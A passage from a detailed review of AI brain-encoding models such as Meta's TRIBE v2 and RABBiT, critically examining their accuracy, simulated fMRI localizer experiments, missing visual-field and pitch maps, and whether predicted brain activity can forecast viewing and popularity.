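| One section of *The Little Prince* | 0.124 | 0.115 to 0.138 |

These differences are large for this kind of data. For comparison, RABBiT's correlation in Broca's area, a frontal language region, averages about 0.19 over four stories.

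TRIBE v2 ran without video input in this comparison, which was less of a disadvantage than it may seem. The volunteers had only listened, so there was no video to give the model, and Meta had trained it to work with missing inputs. Its whole-brain scores were also similar to those Meta reported.

Other details may have favoured RABBiT. Moussa and Toneva gave TRIBE v2 the audio in pieces about 62 seconds long, although it was trained on 100-second windows and may do better with the longer context. They trained RABBiT partly to maximise correlation, the measure used in the test, while Meta trained TRIBE v2 only to minimise squared error. RABBiT is also more specialised, since it cannot process pictures and its main version covers about half of the cortex. These points probably don't account for a lead of 0.10 or more, but an independent comparison would be useful.

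The result also casts some doubt on Meta's decision to keep the embedding models frozen. Moussa and Toneva used the brain data to adjust their speech model slightly, and without this step RABBiT's accuracy fell to about 60 per cent of its full value. Using a speech model more than three times as large made almost no difference. For speech, at least, adapting a small model to brain data may be more useful than starting with a bigger one.

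Moussa and Toneva describe RABBiT as about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2, but the ratio depends on which weights are counted. RABBiT has 12.9 million trained weights and the released version of TRIBE v2 has about 177 million, a 14-fold difference. Meta's full training version, which has an output layer for every volunteer, is several times larger than the released one. Including the frozen models also widens the gap, since TRIBE v2 uses Llama-3.2-3B, which alone has about three billion weights, while RABBiT uses wav2vec 2.0, which has 90 million.

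Another recent model, MIRAGE, beat the first TRIBE model on the Algonauts films, but that result does not show how it compares with v2.

### Adapting to a listener in ten minutes

RABBiT can also adapt to one person, and this changes far less of the model than it does in TRIBE v2. It adjusts only ρ, about 115,000 numbers, and keeps the activity patterns fixed. It can therefore learn when and how strongly each pattern appears in a new listener, but it can't learn new patterns.

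Moussa and Toneva tested this on 19 people who had listened to a 56-minute story. They adapted the model to the first 5 to 40 minutes of each person's scans and tested it on the last ten. For comparison, they fitted ridge regressions, the usual linear models, to the same scans. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with making no use of the person's scans:

| Model | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min |
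|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RABBiT, adapted | +21% | +31% | +48% | +52% | +56% |
| Ridge, speech model adjusted to brain data | −17% | +2% | +28% | +37% | +49% |
| Ridge, ordinary speech model (layer 8) | −9% | +4% | +30% | +43% | +47% |
| Ridge, ordinary speech model (layer 12) | −30% | −9% | +6% | +19% | +26% |

RABBiT's advantage is greatest when there is little data. With 40 minutes of scans, two of the linear models come close.

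The percentages in the table overstate the improvement. After five minutes of adaptation, the average correlation in the language regions rose by only about 0.01, from 0.139, which is a gain of about 7 per cent. The table gives 21 per cent, probably because it averages each region's percentage change, so a region that goes from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as a 100 per cent improvement.

Moussa and Toneva did not fine-tune TRIBE v2 on the same scans, so we don't know which model adapts better. It is also unclear whether RABBiT adapted to the listener or to the story, because the scans used to adapt and test it came from the same recording. The gains were largest in higher-order language regions, where listeners appear to differ most, and this is some evidence that the model adapted to individuals. Adapting it on one story and testing it on another would provide stronger evidence.

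## Which classic brain-imaging experiments does it reproduce?

TRIBE v2 reproduces the main results of several standard experiments on vision and language. When d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated these experiments, the predicted brain maps broadly matched maps from real scans, including the areas known to respond to faces, places, bodies, written words and speech. The match is in the location of activity, not its strength. Some of the simulated language experiments differed considerably from the originals.

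### Localizers and the Individual Brain Charting project

A functional localizer is a short experiment that finds a brain area by what it responds to. To find the area for faces, researchers show a volunteer faces and other objects in the scanner, then subtract the response to the other objects from the response to faces. The resulting contrast map shows where faces evoke more activity.

Such experiments are necessary because these areas lie in roughly the same place in almost everyone, but their exact location varies, so researchers must first find them in each participant (Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025, *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*). The released version of TRIBE v2 can't locate them in an individual, because it predicts only an average brain. Simulated localizers are useful mainly as a test of the model, since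 decades of research have established what the maps should look like.

d'Ascoli and colleagues took their experiments from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a project near Paris that scans the same few people on a large number of tasks. Pinho, Amadon and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping*, describe the group as ten men and two women aged 26 to 40. Using the same people and the same site throughout means that differences between two tasks don't come from different volunteers or scanners. The project has now run more than 80 tasks and publishes the stimuli as well as the scans. According to EBRAINS's *Individual Brain Charting*, the latest release added 18 tasks from 11 people and brought many of them close to 40 hours of scans each.

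This is a fair test in the sense that TRIBE v2 did not learn from any of these scans, and the material is very unlike its training data. A localizer briefly shows a face as a still image, whereas a face in *Friends* moves, talks and belongs to someone in a room. A model that had only learned which brain areas tend to be active together in a typical sitcom scene would probably fail.

The researchers compared the predictions with the average of the IBC volunteers' maps, which suits a model of an average brain. But there were only 12 volunteers, and averaging blurs small brain areas whose location varies from person to person.

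### Faces, places, bodies and written words

For the visual experiment, d'Ascoli and colleagues used the images from two IBC tasks, FaceBody and Visu. They turned each image into a still video and presented the images in random order, for one second every eight seconds. The video model, V-JEPA 2, processes four seconds of video at a time as 64 frames, so an image fills at most 16 of them.

The predicted activity rose in the ventral visual stream, the pathway along the underside of the brain that helps recognise objects, and peaked five seconds after the image appeared. d'Ascoli and colleagues point out that this is the delay expected from the blood response. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the training scans contain the same delay and the researchers also built a five-second shift into the training.

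They then computed a contrast map for each category. At point *p*, the contrast for category *c* is

contrast*ₚ* = *ŷ*ₚ(*c*) − average of *ŷ*ₚ(*k*) over the other categories *k*

where *ŷ*ₚ(*c*) is the average predicted response five seconds after an image of that category. Suppose the predictions at one point are 0.30 for faces, 0.15 for bodies, 0.05 for places and 0.10 for written characters. The other three average 0.10, so the contrast for faces is 0.20.

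The blood response to an image has usually not fully faded after eight seconds, so some of it carries over into the response to the next image. Because the image order is random, the carry-over affects all categories about equally, and the subtraction removes most of it.

Finally, the researchers averaged each map within the 360 parcels of a standard atlas and correlated the predicted and measured values across parcels. The encoding score, by contrast, is a correlation over time.

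The predicted maps included the expected area for each category. Faces activated the fusiform face area (FFA), pictures of places the parahippocampal place area (PPA), bodies the extrastriate body area (EBA), and written characters the visual word-form area (VWFA).

The result for written characters is perhaps the most surprising. A silent image has no speech to transcribe, so Llama contributes nothing, and the prediction depends entirely on how V-JEPA 2 represents the shapes of letters. Writing also appears only occasionally in films and sitcoms.

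d'Ascoli and colleagues call the correlations significant but show their values only in the figures. OwnYourAI's *Unifying Brain Research with AI Foundation Models*, a consulting firm's summary of the paper, gives 0.64 for faces and 0.79 for places. The firm attaches these numbers to the FFA and the PPA, although the correlations describe whole maps, so the figures call for some caution. If they are right, the predictions account for about 41 per cent of the variation between parcels in the measured face map and 62 per cent in the place map.

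"Significant" is again a modest standard, because a correlation of about 0.10 would pass with 360 independent parcels. Neighbouring parcels tend to have similar values, so they aren't independent and an ordinary test is too lenient. The researchers don't describe the test they used.

A high correlation does not prove that the model found the face area. Suppose that in the measured map, 320 parcels show no preference for faces, 36 show a weak preference of 1, and four face-selective parcels show a preference of 3. A prediction of 1 in all 40 responsive parcels and 0 elsewhere would correlate with this map at 0.88, even though it has no peak in the face-selective parcels. Readers therefore also need to check the individual parcels the researchers marked as relevant.

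### Are the marked areas the right ones?

The atlas does not use names such as "fusiform face area", so d'Ascoli and colleagues had to choose a parcel to represent each area. Their list has nine areas but only eight parcels. The five areas for the language experiments match the last five parcels, which leaves three parcels for the four visual areas:

| Area | Parcel, if the list is in order | Comment |
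|---|---|---|
| Face area (FFA) | FFC | A usual choice |
| Body area (EBA) | V4t | Probably only part of the area |
| Place area (PPA) | PH | Not the usual choice |
| Word-form area (VWFA) | None | Missing from the list |

Using PH for the place area looks like a mistake. PH lies towards the outer side of the brain, near the motion area MT, while the place area lies on the inner part of the underside. The name PH is not short for "parahippocampal", and the atlas has three other parcels for the parahippocampal cortex, PHA1, PHA2 and PHA3. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) used all three for the place area, and FFC for the face area.

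A more charitable explanation is that the researchers may have accidentally left out the place area's parcel and used PH for the word-form area, which is closer to PH than the place area is. The published list isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

V4t is a narrow strip beside MT. A response there is reasonable evidence of the body area, but V4t covers only part of that area, which usually extends over several neighbouring parcels.

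This affects the claim that the model recovered the place area in particular, but not the correlations, which use all 360 parcels whatever their names. Outside researchers could check that claim fairly easily by repeating the simulation and looking at PHA1 to PHA3. They could also replace the atlas parcels with outlines based on earlier localizer studies, as in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026).

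### Subtraction or a general linear model?

d'Ascoli and colleagues also describe the visual contrast in two different ways. In the methods section, they write that they simply subtracted the predicted responses at five seconds. In the caption of the figure with the results, they write that they fitted a general linear model (GLM), the usual method for real scans:

*y*(*t*) = *β*₁*x*₁(*t*) + *β*₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + error

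Here *y* is the signal at one point in the brain, and each *x* is the blood response expected if that point reacted to every image in one category. The fit estimates the strengths *β*. Researchers then divide the difference between two strengths by its uncertainty to get a z-score.

The two methods can produce different maps because a small but very consistent difference gets a low value from subtraction and a high z-score from the GLM. A z-score from a simulation also means something different from one based on a scan. In a scan, much of the uncertainty comes from noise. TRIBE v2's predictions contain no random noise, so the uncertainty comes from differences between images of the same category and from any mismatch between the predicted response and the shape that the GLM assumes.

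The maps would probably look similar either way. But anyone who wants to reproduce the correlations needs to know which method produced them.

The description of the GLM for the language experiments also has a problem, probably a slip in the wording. Researchers normally obtain each *x* by combining the stimulus times with the standard shape of the blood response, but d'Ascoli and colleagues write that they combined the model's predicted responses with that shape. Taken literally, this would apply the delay twice, because the predictions already include it.

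### Speech, pain and sentence structure

The language experiments compare five pairs of conditions. In three of them, the model received something quite different from what the volunteers did:

| Contrast | What the volunteers received | What the model received | Where the predictions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and no speech in a film | A film | Clips from other films and series | Auditory association cortex; less strongly, the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
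| Speech and natural sounds | Recorded sounds | Recorded sounds | The same areas |
| Emotional and physical pain | French text | Synthetic English speech | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences and word lists | French text | Synthetic English speech | Left hemisphere, including the temporo-parietal junction |
| Complex and simple sentences | French text | Synthetic English speech | Left hemisphere, especially Broca's area |

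OwnYourAI gives a correlation of 0.79 for speech against no speech and 0.50 for emotional against physical pain. If the second figure is right, the predicted map accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between parcels. The pain experiment uses sentences about pain, so it concerns how people understand those sentences rather than how the brain responds to being hurt.

D'Ascoli and colleagues report the pattern that linguists and neuroscientists would expect for the last two contrasts. Sentences evoke more activity than word lists in areas associated with meaning, and complex sentences evoke more than simple ones in areas associated with grammar. Both differences are larger in the left hemisphere, but the researchers do not say by how much.

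### How the language experiments differed from the originals

The first speech experiment is the weakest test. The researchers could not download the original film, so they used clips from the Algonauts data, which consist mostly of *Friends*. TRIBE v2 was trained on these data, and the researchers do not say whether they held these clips out of training.

The measured map came from different people watching a different film, so the model could not have matched it by memorising the scans. But speech in *Friends* probably activates much the same brain areas as speech in any other film. The correlation of 0.79 is therefore less impressive than it seems, because it shows that the model learned a typical speech map but does not show that it can predict the response to new material.

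It is unclear which task the second speech experiment used, because the caption names ArchiSocial and the methods section names Audio. Pinho and colleagues describe ArchiSocial as a task in which volunteers listened to short samples of human voices and natural sounds. Samples of human voices can include laughter or coughing, so ArchiSocial may not be a pure test of speech.

The sentence experiments changed more. Individual Brain Charting's *All tasks* describes the original, in which volunteers saw ten French words on a screen, one after another, over four seconds. They then saw another word and pressed a button to say whether it had been in the sequence. d'Ascoli and colleagues translated the sentences into English, then used the model's usual procedure for text, which converts it to synthetic speech and runs speech recognition on the result.

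The predicted response to a ten-word sentence begins in the primary auditory cortex after three seconds and then spreads to the language network, as expected for a listener. But the IBC volunteers read the words silently, so their responses would have begun in the visual cortex.

The subtraction removes much of this problem. If the model hears both the sentences and the word lists, the response to sound as such largely cancels out. But other differences remain:

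- A synthetic voice may read a sentence with a different melody and rhythm from a list, while the screen gave every word the same amount of time.
- Speech recognition relies partly on context and may make more mistakes with lists. Llama would then receive the wrong words.
- Translation can change the number of words and the structure of a sentence. The IBC researchers counted a sentence as complex if it had more than one clause, and not every translation preserves this.
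- A list is usually harder to remember than a sentence, so some of the measured difference may come from the effort of remembering, which TRIBE v2 cannot take into account.

These changes make the result harder to interpret, but it still has some value. If the predicted and measured maps agree even though one comes from spoken English and the other from written French, the model may have captured something general about sentences. The maps could also agree for other reasons, for example if the synthetic voice's rhythm happens to affect the same areas. Playing the translated recordings to volunteers in a scanner would help distinguish these explanations.

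### What does it mean to "recover" a finding?

d'Ascoli and colleagues write that the model "recovers" classic findings. What they show is that predicted and measured activity have a similar pattern across the brain. As with the encoding score, a high correlation does not show that the size of the differences is right.

The findings were also well known in advance. The researchers used about six of IBC's more than 80 tasks, and The Decoder's statement that the model found the right visual areas "every time" refers to four categories of images. The researchers had good reason to leave out many of the other tasks, which involve pressing buttons or doing mental arithmetic, but they could have included some. In one IBC task, for example, volunteers look at horizontal and vertical checkerboards. These differ in where things are in the field of view, which is information that TRIBE v2 discards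 when it averages over the picture.

*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) lists three well-established results that Meta's researchers did not test: the map of the visual field, the map of pitch, and the response to motion in area MT. Success on a chosen set of known findings is weak evidence of how often the model would be wrong about an unknown one.

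Three further comparisons would make the results easier to judge. The first is a noise ceiling, which the researchers could estimate by correlating the average map of half of the IBC volunteers with the other half's. If real maps correlate at only 0.70, a prediction that reaches 0.64 is excellent. The second is the linear baseline, which they do not report for these experiments. The baseline might also predict the face area, since V-JEPA 2's embeddings probably already separate faces from houses. The third is contrasts that produce no difference in real brains, which would show whether the model wrongly predicts one.

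### Experiments on a model before experiments on people

d'Ascoli and colleagues propose using TRIBE v2 to pilot studies. A researcher who wants to compare two kinds of sentences could first run several versions of the experiment on the model, then scan people only with the version that produces the clearest difference.

This could save scanner time, but the model can replace only part of a pilot study. Researchers also use pilots to decide how many people to scan, which depends on the size of the effect and how much it varies between people. The simulated localizers do not test effect size, and a model of the average brain cannot show how much the effect varies.

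The idea of experimenting on a model of the brain is older than TRIBE v2. In *Computational language modeling and the promise of in silico experimentation* (2024), Jain and colleagues argued that such experiments could combine the strengths of two existing methods. Controlled experiments isolate one factor, but the results may not apply to everyday language. Natural stories are more realistic, but many things change in them at once. Researchers can use a model trained on natural stories to test controlled sentences without scanning anyone again.

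Other researchers have used simulations to look for new findings. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (2025) describes running millions of images through an encoding model to find what activates areas beyond the visual cortex. This produced hypotheses and sets of images that future studies could use to test them in a scanner.

Some researchers have already tested model predictions in real brains. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, used simulated responses to find images that make two visual areas respond alike or differently, then checked the results against scans of other people. Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* includes a similar test of BrainDiVE, a method that generates images to activate a chosen brain area. In scans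 of 12 new volunteers, these images activated the intended areas more selectively than natural images did. The researchers could also activate one of two face areas more than the other.

This is stronger evidence than reproducing a known result, because the prediction came before the scan. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared TRIBE v2 only with existing scans.

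## How far can its simulated experiments be trusted?

TRIBE v2's simulated experiments are most reliable when they compare kinds of things, such as faces with places or moving dots with still ones. They fail when the result depends on where something appears on the screen or on a tone's pitch, and the model can't simulate an experiment in which only the viewer's task changes. The evidence comes mainly from three small outside studies published between May and November 2026. All three compared the model's predictions with earlier findings, without running new scans.

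### Maps of the visual field

The early visual areas contain a map of the field of view, an arrangement called retinotopy. Neighbouring points on the cortex respond to neighbouring places in view, and each hemisphere covers the opposite side of the field. The map's two coordinates are polar angle, which is the direction from the centre of gaze, like the direction of a clock hand, and eccentricity, which is the distance from that centre.

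*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, by Jakub Strawa of StrawAI in Kraków, looked for this map in TRIBE v2's predictions. TRIBE v2 averages its video embeddings over the whole picture, so Strawa predicted before running the model that it would show no left-right difference and no map of polar angle.

The test used the same kinds of video that researchers use to map real brains: a checkerboard wedge that turns like a clock hand, a ring that grows and shrinks, and a checkerboard that flickers on only one side of the screen. For each point in the visual cortex, the analysis then searched for the patch of screen that best explained the predicted signal. In its basic form, this method assumes that

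response(*t*) = Σ pattern(*x*, *y*, *t*) × exp(−[(*x* − *x*₀)² + (*y* − *y*₀)²] / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the screen, (*x*₀, *y*₀) is the centre of the patch and σ is its size. If the model has a map, the centres should shift smoothly from one point on the cortex to the next, as they do in atlases of the human brain.

A missing map could also mean that the analysis doesn't work. Strawa therefore first tested the analysis on a simple stand-in program that generates artificial brain responses. One version had built-in maps of the visual field and of pitch. In the other, visual points responded only to overall properties of the image, such as the area covered by the pattern, and auditory points responded only to whether there was any sound.

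| Test | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the opposite side of the screen (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Match with the atlas for polar angle (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Points whose patch lies on the correct side | 100% | 52–57% | 61% |
| Spread of preferred pitch (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Order of preferred pitch along the primary auditory cortex (correlation) | −0.99 | 0.12 | −0.07 |

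TRIBE v2's results are close to those of the stand-in without maps, and they stayed close when Strawa changed the width of the wedge, the size of the ring and the soundtrack.

The result for eccentricity depended on how the ring was drawn. With the standard ring, the predicted map had a correlation of −0.13 with the atlas. When Strawa redrew the ring so that it always covered the same area, the correlation rose to 0.47. It was 0.44 with rings drawn for a smaller field of view and 0.76 with rings drawn for a larger one. A real map should not depend on such details. Strawa suspects that the model responds to some overall property of the image that changes with the ring, but the tests don't show which. A researcher who had tried only the larger field of view could easily have reported that TRIBE v2 has a map of eccentricity.

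Another result doesn't quite fit the explanation that averaging removes all information about position. A turning wedge passes each place once per turn but has the same tilt twice per turn, so a signal that peaks once per turn suggests sensitivity to position. TRIBE v2's predictions mostly followed the once-per-turn pattern. Strawa suggests that this could be a general response to the wedge, or that some coarse information about position survives. The average may still contain traces of the layout because the video model processes all the patches of the picture together before the averaging.

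Averaging is nevertheless the most likely cause of the missing map, although Strawa did not modify the model to check. More training would not restore information that the input lacks. Preserving positions in the embeddings might not be enough either, because the brain's map follows the direction of gaze and people watching a film usually move their eyes. A future model might also need data on where the volunteers were looking.

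### Why is there no map of pitch?

The auditory cortex has a similar map, called tonotopy, in which neighbouring points respond most strongly to neighbouring frequencies. Strawa tested it with tones that rose and fell through five octaves, from 175 to 5,600 hertz.

The predicted activity responded strongly to the tones and dropped during silence, but almost every point responded most strongly at around 1,200 hertz. For the middle half of the points, this peak frequency varied by only 0.14 octaves, or about 10 per cent. Making all the tones equally loud to a human listener did not change the result. The primary auditory cortex has only about 45 points on this surface, but this coarse resolution probably doesn't explain the result, because the analysis found the stand-in's built-in map at the same resolution.

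Averaging over the picture can't explain this failure, since it affects only the video. Strawa suggests that the failure could come from the training recordings, which contain mostly speech and film sound, from the audio model's embeddings, or from the way TRIBE v2 combines those embeddings. The embeddings are a plausible cause because the released version uses only the later half of the audio model's layers, which may retain less detail about pitch. Retraining TRIBE v2 with the earlier layers would test this fairly directly.

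### Motion, and images made for one brain area

TRIBE v2 did well on motion. Strawa compared the predicted responses to moving and still dots, then selected the 1 per cent of points with the largest difference. Of these, 22 per cent lay in MT+, the brain's main motion area. That is more than 50 times the share expected by chance, since MT+ covers only 0.42 per cent of the cortex. MT+ is too small to contain more than 42 per cent of the selected points.

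The result was also weaker when Strawa removed the videos' silent soundtrack. The share fell from 22 to 10.7 per cent, even though the videos looked and sounded the same. The model still placed motion correctly, but the sizes of two simulated effects can be compared only if such settings are identical.

Bladon and Bent, of Duke University, worked in the opposite direction. They chose a brain area and searched for the image that would produce the strongest predicted response there. The search starts with a random image. The computer works out how each small change to the image would affect the predicted response, makes the changes that increase it, and repeats this 3,000 times. This is a form of gradient ascent, and the quantity it maximises is

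score = average response in the target area − average response elsewhere − 0.001 × ‖*S*‖²

where *S* contains the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image. The second term penalises images that activate the whole cortex, and the third discourages artificial-looking fine texture. Bladon and Bent ran the search five times for each of seven areas, with the same settings throughout:

| Area | What it is known to respond to | What the images showed | Best predicted response |
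|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.16 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much like V1, with more junctions | 0.14 |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Larger patterns | 0.18 |
| V4 | Curves and parts of shapes | Curves two to three times the scale of V1's | 0.29 |
| MT | Motion | Streaks, as in a long-exposure photograph | 0.49 |
| Face area | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths | 0.34 |
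| Place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.27 |

The images for V1 to V4 don't contradict the missing map, because they show what each area responds to, not where in view that thing appears. The streaks for MT are surprising, since the search could produce only still images. But in people, MT also responds to photographs that suggest movement, and Strawa's dots provide separate evidence with real movement. The images for the place area don't look like places, and Bladon and Bent don't claim that they do.

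The evidence is mostly Bladon and Bent's own visual impressions of the images, and in their published grid they replaced one of the face images with the clearest face the method had ever produced. A better test would be to have people match images with areas without knowing which area each image was meant to target. The images are also not always specific to their target. The image for V3 produced a stronger response in V4 than in V3 (0.25 against 0.18), and the image for V2 produced a slightly stronger response in V1 than in V2 (0.16 against 0.14), although the paper lists only V3 as an exception.

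For the face area, the best image from the search scored 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face and 0.04 for a drawing. Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph and one drawing, but they doubt that their image is really four times as face-like as the photograph. The search probably found patterns that exploit quirks of the model. A colour version scored almost the same, partly because of a fine pink and teal texture. Researchers who use TRIBE v2 to find the "best" stimulus therefore risk choosing one that works only on the model. It would be safer to search among real photographs and then test the highest-scoring ones in a scanner.

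### A chart study without the questions

*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* covers material much less like films. In the original study, 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about data shown either as a bubble chart, with a circle for each observation, or as a three-dimensional surface resembling a landscape. One experiment used colour and the other greyscale.

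Nasirzadeh Orang and While, of Youngstown State University, obtained the original charts, 60 pairs for each experiment, and turned each chart into a silent three-second video. For each pair, they subtracted the predicted response to the bubble chart from the predicted response to the surface chart, and averaged the differences. They then checked, in each part of the cortex where the human study had found a difference, whether the same type of chart produced the stronger predicted response.

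The direction matched in 7 of 9 places for the colour charts and 4 of 5 for the greyscale ones. If each direction were a coin toss, 11 or more matches out of 14 would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher because some regions appear in both experiments, which means the results aren't independent.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While report that the agreement was concentrated in visual regions. The counts are weak support for this, with 7 matches out of 8 in visual regions and 4 out of 6 elsewhere. The sizes of the predicted differences are stronger evidence, since they reached 0.14 in visual regions but were between 0.01 and 0.02 for all four matches elsewhere. Those four differences are very small given that most predicted values in an ordinary video range from about −0.35 to 0.54.

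The missing questions may explain the weak frontal responses. The volunteers had to remember values, compare them and choose an answer, while the model received only the chart. But the model also predicted a stronger response to surface charts in the left superior parietal lobule, where the original colour experiment had found the reverse. Nasirzadeh Orang and While don't think the missing task easily explains this reversal. The loss of position may contribute to it, since reading a bubble chart involves locating many separate circles.

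A simpler model might have matched just as many directions. For example, a surface and a scatter of circles differ in shading and in how much of the picture they fill, and the researchers did not test whether such basic differences would be enough to produce the matches.

### Task, attention and variation

TRIBE v2 accepts language only as speech or text converted to speech, so a researcher could add a spoken question to a chart. The model would then predict the brain response of someone hearing the question, but nothing in its design would make it work out an answer.

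Attention is a similar problem. Suppose volunteers see a picture of a face overlaid on a house and concentrate first on the face, then on the house. Their brain responses differ, but TRIBE v2 receives the same picture both times and makes the same prediction. The simulated effect is exactly zero because of the model's design, so it isn't evidence that attention has no effect. The problem is probably smaller for films, because directors guide most viewers' attention to the same things.

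The predictions also lack the variation found between people and between repeated scans of one person. In the chart study, the predicted difference in one frontal region was −0.011, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.012 to −0.010. The interval is narrow because it reflects only differences between charts, so it can't show whether a study of 20 people would detect the effect.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions at the usual significance level, a study that shows both to everyone needs roughly

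number of people = 8 × (standard deviation between people / average difference)²

If an effect averages 0.1, a study needs 32 people when the standard deviation is 0.2, but 128 when it is 0.4. Researchers can't use TRIBE v2 to determine which case applies.

In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Meta's researchers tested how far the model's predictions can replace real scans. They trained decoders on real scans, predicted responses or both to identify which image a person had seen, then tested them all on real scans. Linear decoders trained only on predicted responses did no better than chance on one dataset and slightly better than chance on the other. More complex decoders did better than chance on both.

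The predictions were more useful as a supplement to real scans. On the first dataset, 7 hours of real scans plus predictions worked as well as 10 hours of scans alone. On the second, 4 hours plus predictions worked as well as about 13 hours of scans alone. The benefit shrank when the researchers assigned the predictions to the wrong images, so TRIBE v2 captures something about individual images. But adding more predictions eventually stopped helping or made the decoders worse.

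### Do brain models miss the story?

In the essay *When Brain Models See Movies but Miss the Story*, Yanjiang (2026) claims that brain models fail to capture the story of films. The main evidence is that the Algonauts baseline model scored lower on unfamiliar films, but that was a simple linear model, not TRIBE v2. Unfamiliar films also look and sound different, so the lower score doesn't show that the model missed the plot.

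The worry is still reasonable, because a model can predict much of the brain's response to a film without representing the plot. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) found that in most brain networks, features from an image-recognition model explained more activity than scene descriptions did, and features describing social content added almost nothing. Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization*, warns that accurate models may have learned details of particular stimuli instead of more abstract properties. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which studied models of the mouse visual cortex, found that accuracy is informative but doesn't fully describe what a model represents internally.

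Experiments that depend on long plots are difficult to simulate with TRIBE v2, because its main information about earlier scenes is a few minutes of preceding dialogue. If a character silently hides a letter in the first scene and someone finds it an hour later, the model's input for the later scene contains nothing from the first.

Researchers could test this by scanning people who watch a film's scenes in the original order and others who watch them in a random order. The pictures and sounds within each scene would be the same, so differences in their brain responses would come mostly from the story. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) suggests finer distinctions between understanding a character's motives, noticing where one event ends and another begins, connecting several scenes, and summarising the narrative. No published study appears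 to have tested TRIBE v2 in these ways.

### Which questions can the model pilot?

As a rule, TRIBE v2 is suitable for planning experiments whose conditions differ in what people see or hear, but not those whose conditions differ only in where something appears, the pitch of a tone, or what people do with the information.

| Question | Can TRIBE v2 help? |
|---|---|
| Which areas respond more to faces than places, speech than other sounds, or moving than still images? | Yes, as a first estimate |
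| Which of two designs produces a stronger response in the visual cortex? | Perhaps, but only for the direction of the difference |
| Does the response depend on position on the screen or on pitch? | No |
| Does an instruction, a decision or a shift of attention change the response? | No |
| How many volunteers does the study need? | No |
| Does the brain respond differently when the viewer has followed the plot? | Unknown |

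Even for suitable questions, researchers should repeat the simulation with changes that shouldn't matter, such as resizing the images or removing the silent soundtrack. If the predicted effect disappears, the simulation is a poor basis for choosing what to scan.

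## Can its predictions forecast what people watch again or remember?

So far there is no good evidence that TRIBE v2's predictions can forecast which parts of a video people will watch again. The predictions carry some information about which clips people will remember, but on one of two datasets the model's input video features did better. The hope that predicted brain activity could forecast behaviour comes from studies that measured activity with scanners. In those studies, activity in a small reward-related structure forecast the success of songs, crowdfunding projects and online videos. The released model does not predict activity in that structure.

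### Forecasts from real scans

For *A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (2011), Berns and Moore played 15-second clips of songs by little-known musicians to 27 teenagers in a scanner. About three years later they looked up the sales, which were available for 87 of the 120 songs. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards, correlated with the logarithm of sales at 0.32. The teenagers' own ratings of the songs correlated with sales at only 0.11, which could easily be chance.

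A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation. When Berns and Moore used brain activity to sort songs into hits and flops, with 15,000 copies sold as the dividing line, they identified 80 per cent of the flops but only 30 per cent of the hits. The average of 55 per cent is slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) asked 30 people in a scanner whether they would fund each of 36 documentary films on the website Kickstarter. Half of the projects later reached their funding goal. Predictions based on the volunteers' brain activity were correct 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent for predictions based on their choices and ratings. In a second study, with 32 people and 36 projects, the figures were 61.1 and 55.8 per cent. The nucleus accumbens was the only brain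 region whose activity forecast the outcome in both studies.

With 36 projects, an accuracy of 59.1 per cent is only about three more correct predictions than chance would give. The type of picture on the project's page was a better guide. In the first study, 83 per cent of the projects that showed a face reached their goal, compared with 50 per cent of those that showed text and 17 per cent of those that showed a place. There were about 12 projects of each kind, so predicting success for every face and failure for every place would have been right for roughly 26 of the 36, or 72 per cent, even with the text projects left to chance. This comparison favours the picture rule, because the rule was derived from the same outcomes it predicts, and the accumbens result held when the researchers controlled for the type of picture. But it shows why a forecast from brain activity needs to be compared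 with a forecast from the content alone.

*Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market* (Tong, Acikalin and colleagues, 2020), a study of 32 YouTube videos, is the closest precedent for TRIBE v2. Activity in volunteers' nucleus accumbens during the first four seconds of a video correlated at 0.46 with the logarithm of its daily YouTube views. Activity averaged over the whole video did not forecast views, and neither did the volunteers' choices or ratings. How long the volunteers watched was the best single predictor of how long people watched on YouTube, accounting for 35 per cent of the variation. Brain activity accounted for 16 per cent, and a model combining both with ratings accounted for 51 per cent.

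Other studies point the same way but vary in strength. Fuqua School of Business' *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success* describes a study in which activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the accumbens, predicted the success of television advertisements better than other neurological measures did. *Your Brain on the Movies* mentions an earlier study of film trailers that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The EEG measurements explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in people's preferences and in box-office success.

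### Could a model of the average brain do the same?

There is a reasonable argument that it could. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, describe the value of option *o* to person *i* as

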